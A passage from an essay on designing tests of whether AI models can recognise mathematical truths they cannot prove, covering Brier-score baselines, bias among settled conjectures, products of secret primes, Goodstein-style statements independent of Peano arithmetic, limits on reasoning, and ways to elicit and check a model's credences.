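Suppose that 70% of the settled conjectures turn out to be true. A program that always answers 0.7 then has a Brier score of

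0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

A model must score below 0.21 to beat the program. If its verdicts are right 80% of the time and it always gives them a credence of 0.8, it scores 0.16. But overconfidence can hide real skill. A model that is right 75% of the time but always gives its verdicts a credence of 0.99 scores 0.245, worse than the program. Researchers should therefore also report the AUROC, this time comparing true conjectures with false ones.

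A test would need about 150 settled conjectures to have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing a model that is 80% accurate from the 70% accuracy of always answering "true", at the usual 5% significance level. Always answering "true" would get about 105 of the 150 right, and the model would get about 120. The difference of 15 comes entirely from the conjectures that the model calls false. For example, it might call 35 false, of which about 25 are false and 10 are true.

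Until recently, this test would have taken decades. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimated that notable conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years, though it warned of biases in the data. At that rate, 150 of 500 conjectures would be settled after about 51 years. Researchers can now get answers sooner by paying to run AI models. Adamczewski expects that the best models of August 2026 could settle about 216 of his 492 sequence conjectures for at most $200 each.

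Many of those would be too easy, because the model under test could prove or refute them itself. Models had already settled 147 of the 492 for $50 each, which leaves only about 70 that need the larger budget. A test with 150 such cases would have to start with more than 1,000 conjectures. The dataset that Jenne and colleagues sampled is large enough and grows every week. Its June 2026 snapshot held 1,924 conjectures that had passed two rounds of automatic checks.

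A problem listed as open may already have been solved. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 Erdős problems changed to "solved" on a public list, but some had been solved years earlier, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Researchers also have to settle the exact wording of each conjecture in advance, preferably in Lean. Khaitan and colleagues had one model translate each Lean statement back into literal English and another compare the result with the original conjecture. On an early draft, this check caught a missing condition that would have made one theorem vacuous.

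### Easy conjectures are settled first

Conjectures that are settled early are a biased sample. Suppose researchers register 1,000 conjectures, of which 700 are true. Counterexamples are often quicker to find than proofs, so after a year there might be 150 refutations and only 70 proofs. In that case, 32% of the settled conjectures would be true. A model that gave every conjecture a 0.7 probability of being true, the correct proportion for the full set, would have a Brier score of 0.36 on the settled ones. A program that always answered 0.3 would get a better score of 0.22, since lower Brier scores are better.

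One remedy is to also ask the model how likely a conjecture is to be proved if someone settles it by a given date. Researchers can properly score that answer on the settled conjectures alone. But a model could answer well by knowing that shallow counterexamples turn up early, so researchers still need its credence in the conjecture itself. They could also put the same large effort into settling every conjecture in a random sample, which would leave fewer unsettled, though the hardest would still be among them.

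Researchers could ask a model to predict which conjectures are true among those it has tried and failed to settle, then compare its accuracy with a baseline. Beating the baseline would be evidence of recognition. The baseline should use everything except the mathematics, including each conjecture's age, its source and how much attention it has received. Its designers must fix it in advance, since nobody will know what share of the conjectures are true until later. Researchers should also record specialists' opinions, because a model might only be repeating them. If a model did no better than the baseline on several hundred conjectures, that would be strong evidence against recognition for conjectures of that kind.

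### Numbers with secret factors

Examiners can also know the answer to a question because they built it. For example, they can toss a coin to decide whether to multiply two or three large random primes, choosing the primes so that the product has 4,096 binary digits. They then give the model only the product and ask how many prime factors it has. A model that always gives the same answer would score about 50%, and it can't have learned the answer from a textbook.

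The examiner has to avoid leaving clues about whether a number is the product of two primes or three. If every prime leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, a product of two leaves 1 and a product of three leaves 3, so the last two binary digits reveal the answer. The leading digits could also reveal it, because products of two and of three random primes are distributed differently. To prevent this, the examiner can pick a random target first and choose the last prime so that the product is close to it.

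The correct answer has a short proof, consisting of the factors and a proof that each is prime, but the model is unlikely to find it. *On the Semantic Security of NTRU* (2025) explains that multiplying large primes is easy but factoring the product is very hard, and that most cryptography depends on unproved computational assumptions. *Notions for RSA integers* (2011) states one of these assumptions precisely, that no efficient method factors products of two primes of the same length.

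The test depends on a stronger assumption than the difficulty of factoring. Anyone who can factor the numbers can count their factors, but somebody might discover how to count the factors without finding them. Cryptographers often assume that even yes-or-no questions like this are intractable. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) gives the example of deciding whether one element of an algebraic group is related to two others or was picked independently. In 1988 Manuel Blum, Paul Feldman and Silvio Micali based a form of zero-knowledge proof on the assumption that nobody can efficiently tell products of two primes from products of three.

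A language model is a program, so if no practical program can tell the two kinds of number apart, neither can a language model, however much mathematics it was trained on. It should then get about 500 answers out of 1,000 right. The chance of getting at least 550 right by guessing is less than one in a thousand.

If a model did reach 550, the most likely cause would be a clue in the numbers, so a second team should repeat the test with its own software. If that team got the same result and the model could not produce the factors, it would be the clearest known case of recognition without proof, because the result would rule out memory, bias and any known method of derivation. It would also be a discovery in number theory, since the model would contain an efficient test that nobody knew existed.

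We would learn much less from a failure. It would count against the idea that models have a general sense for truth that works where calculation doesn't. But the examiner chose these numbers to have no visible pattern, whereas a conjecture about primes or knots usually has some structure to reason from. The model's credences would still be informative, because the right credence for every number is 0.5. If a model often answered 0.9, we would know that its confidence doesn't depend on having evidence.

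### Goodstein's theorem

Neither of these designs reliably tests the other meaning of "cannot prove", in which the formal system has no proof at all. For that, the examiner needs statements that are independent of a weak system but provable in a stronger one. The best-known example for PA is a theorem that Reuben Goodstein published in 1944. It concerns sequences like this one, which starts from 4:

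1. Write the number using powers of 2, including in the exponents. Here, 4 = 2².
2. Change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1. This gives 3³ − 1 = 26.
3. Write 26 using powers of 3, as 2 × 3² + 2 × 3 + 2. Change every 3 to a 4 and subtract 1, which gives 41.
4. Continue in the same way, with 5, 6, 7 and so on. The next numbers are 60, 83 and 109.

Goodstein's theorem is that every Goodstein sequence eventually reaches 0. For the sequence starting at 4, the number of steps this takes has more than 121 million digits.

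The proof replaces the changing base with an infinite ordinal. Changing a 3 to a 4 then makes no difference, while subtracting 1 always produces a smaller ordinal. Ordinals cannot keep getting smaller forever, so the sequence must end. For each starting number, PA can prove that the sequence reaches 0, but Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove the general theorem that this happens for every starting number.

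If a model calls Goodstein's theorem true, that doesn't show it can recognise truths it cannot prove, because it has read about the theorem. Any example with a name will have the same problem. *Mathematical Incompleteness Results in First-Order Peano Arithmetic* (2021), a history of such results, cites entries on Goodstein's theorem in both Wikipedia and MathWorld. Newer variants have also been published. The references of *A walk with Goodstein* (2020) include several that use the fast-growing Ackermann function, one of which is unprovable even in systems much stronger than Peano arithmetic.

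### Making fresh independent statements

Consistency statements are the easiest to produce in bulk. Any extra axiom A yields the claim that PA + A is consistent. If the claim is true, PA cannot prove it, since it implies that PA is consistent. If PA refutes A, the claim is false. An examiner could write thousands of these claims, half of them false. But to answer them, a model needs only to accept the textbook view that PA is consistent and judge whether PA refutes A, which is an ordinary problem in arithmetic.

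A better method is to invent new processes like Goodstein's. The examiner writes random rules for rearranging some structure, such as a tree of symbols, and secretly assigns an ordinal to each of its states. In a true example, every move lowers the ordinal, so the process always stops. The examiner makes a matching false example by changing one rule so that some starting positions lead to an endless loop. The examiner must also prove that the stopping of the true processes cannot be proved in PA, for instance by building them to run at least as long as Goodstein's sequences. A program then translates each process into an unfamiliar notation. Nobody seems to have built such a collection, and proving independence for each family of rules would take a lot of work.

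If a model sorted these processes well, unseen PA proofs could not explain its correct "always stops" verdicts, because no such proofs exist. The false twins would expose a bias towards "true". But a model that has read about ordinals might have found the hidden assignment. It would then have a proof in a stronger system, so it would have recognised a truth that PA cannot prove but that the model can. If it succeeded only when the notation looked like Goodstein's, recall would explain its success.

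The cleanest version of this test would use a model trained from scratch on mathematics that Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove, without any text about ordinals or set theory. If that model sorted new processes correctly, it would have gone beyond the system it learned from. If it failed, the model might simply be too weak, so researchers should first check that it does well on similar processes that PA can prove will stop.

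### Controls for hidden derivation

Each design also needs a check on whether the model worked out the answer. The most direct check is to limit the model's written reasoning. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models how likely they were to succeed at 1,140 programming tasks. They set the reasoning budget to zero because a model could otherwise have solved the task in hidden reasoning before giving its estimate. All the models were overconfident, but most ranked the tasks better than chance.

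Models can do some reasoning without writing it down, though perhaps not much. *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that models' internal activity reflects only a short stretch of the reasoning ahead. Written reasoning remains critical for tasks with many steps. A one-word verdict is therefore unlikely to rest on a long derivation.

Researchers should ask each question several times with different limits on reasoning, such as one word, 200 words and 20,000 words. Banning reasoning entirely would also rule out short heuristic arguments like the one for Goldbach's conjecture. If accuracy starts near chance and rises with the limit, the model is probably deriving its answers. If accuracy is already high at one word and hardly improves, derivation doesn't explain it well. The intermediate transcripts would show whether the model used a heuristic argument or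 most of a proof.

Afterwards, the researchers should give the same model a large budget and ask it to prove or refute each statement in Lean. They can then score its earlier credences separately on the statements it could not settle. They have to state the budget and recalculate the base rate for these statements, since the proportion that are true may differ from that in the full set.

### Getting a credence out of a model

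There are several ways to measure a model's credence, and they often disagree:

- **Stated probability.** The researcher asks for a number. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that the answers are often too high. Asking for a probability for every possible answer helps on some datasets, but it made one small model's estimates worse on olympiad mathematics.
- **Token probability.** The researcher reads off the probability that the model assigns to the words of an answer, such as "true".
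- **Agreement between attempts.** The researcher asks the same question many times and counts the answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combines this with stated confidence, by averaging the confidence of the attempts that gave the commonest answer.
- **Training.** Developers can reward a model according to a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which an honest credence gets the best expected score. The Brier score is proper. A model whose real credence is 0.6 expects a score of 0.24 if it says so and 0.33 if it claims 0.9.

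*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review of these methods, reports that changing the prompt does not consistently correct overconfidence, but combining repeated sampling with stated confidence can help. For models trained on human feedback, stated probabilities can be better calibrated than token probabilities.

Small details of the procedure can decide whether a model's token probabilities or its stated probabilities look better. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it when they read its token probability. This raised the average AUROC of the token probabilities from 0.568 to 0.757, while the average for the stated probabilities stayed at 0.702. In eight of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change clearly reversed which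 method ranked the answers better.

Anyone running a registered test should fix the exact prompt and method beforehand, or they could later pick the version that gave the best results. Asking about each conjecture and its negation in separate conversations would also help. If a model gives both a probability of 0.8, the answers show only a tendency to agree, and averaging 0.8 with 1 − 0.8 corrects its credence in the conjecture to 0.5.

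### Statements without an answer key

All these designs need somebody to learn the answer eventually, which won't happen for a statement that is independent of every system we accept. Adamczewski mentions that one of his sequence conjectures could be independent of Lean's axioms, in which case no model could ever score a point on it. A counterexample may still show that a model was wrong to call a Π1 statement true, but if the statement is true and independent, nothing will ever confirm the model's verdict.

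Researchers can still check whether a model's credences are coherent. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) calculated how much a gambler could be sure of winning by betting against models' forecasts of share prices. In one case, a model gave 0.40 and 0.38 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.82, rather than 0.78, to the two combined. This test doesn't require knowing the right answers, and it would work for mathematics. For instance, a model should give the same credence to the Riemann hypothesis and to a disguised version of the equivalent inequality about divisors. But Andrews and Sarkar stress that coherence does not guarantee accuracy. A model that was certain of a consistent set of falsehoods would pass the test.

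The only other evidence is an AI model's record on statements that somebody can settle. There is a reasonable case for extrapolating from it, because the strength of a heuristic argument doesn't depend on whether a proof exists. The random model of the primes, for example, supports Goldbach's conjecture equally well whether or not ZFC can prove it, so an AI model that judges such arguments well should not get worse at the limit of what ZFC proves. Researchers could test this with a weaker system, by comparing a model's accuracy on statements that PA proves with its accuracy on equally difficult ones that PA can't prove but a stronger system can. If accuracy were the same on both, there would be some reason to expect that it wouldn't fall at the limit of ZFC either.

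Human experience also suggests that mathematicians' judgement can be sounder than their proofs. According to *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay on mistakes in mathematics, flawed published proofs seem to have true conclusions much more often than false ones. Mathematicians were apparently judging the claims by something besides the written steps. However, the comparison covers only claims that somebody later managed to check.

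The case against extrapolating from a model's record is that the record cannot separate truth from provability. If ZFC is sound, a model that tracks which statements are true and a model that tracks which ones ZFC can prove would give the same verdict on every statement that ZFC settles. They would therefore get identical marks on any test marked with ZFC proofs and refutations, and training on proved theorems would reward them equally. They would differ only on statements that ZFC does not settle, where no such proof or refutation is available to check their answers. Tests with statements independent of PA can catch a model that tracks provability in PA, but one that tracks provability in ZFC would pass.

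The settled statements may also differ from the rest in kind. They were settled because a person or a machine could find a reason for the answer. Dyson's statement about powers of 2 and 5 may be true without such a reason, and a model that had learned to look for one might wrongly call it false.

Extrapolating from a model's record on statements with known answers is most convincing for a conjecture like Goldbach's, where the model can produce an argument whose other predictions people can test. It is less convincing for the consistency of a new and very strong axiom, since few comparable cases have known answers. A good record in number theory would be hardly any reason to believe a model's prediction that a small Turing machine runs forever if nobody designed the machine and no known axiom settles whether it halts.
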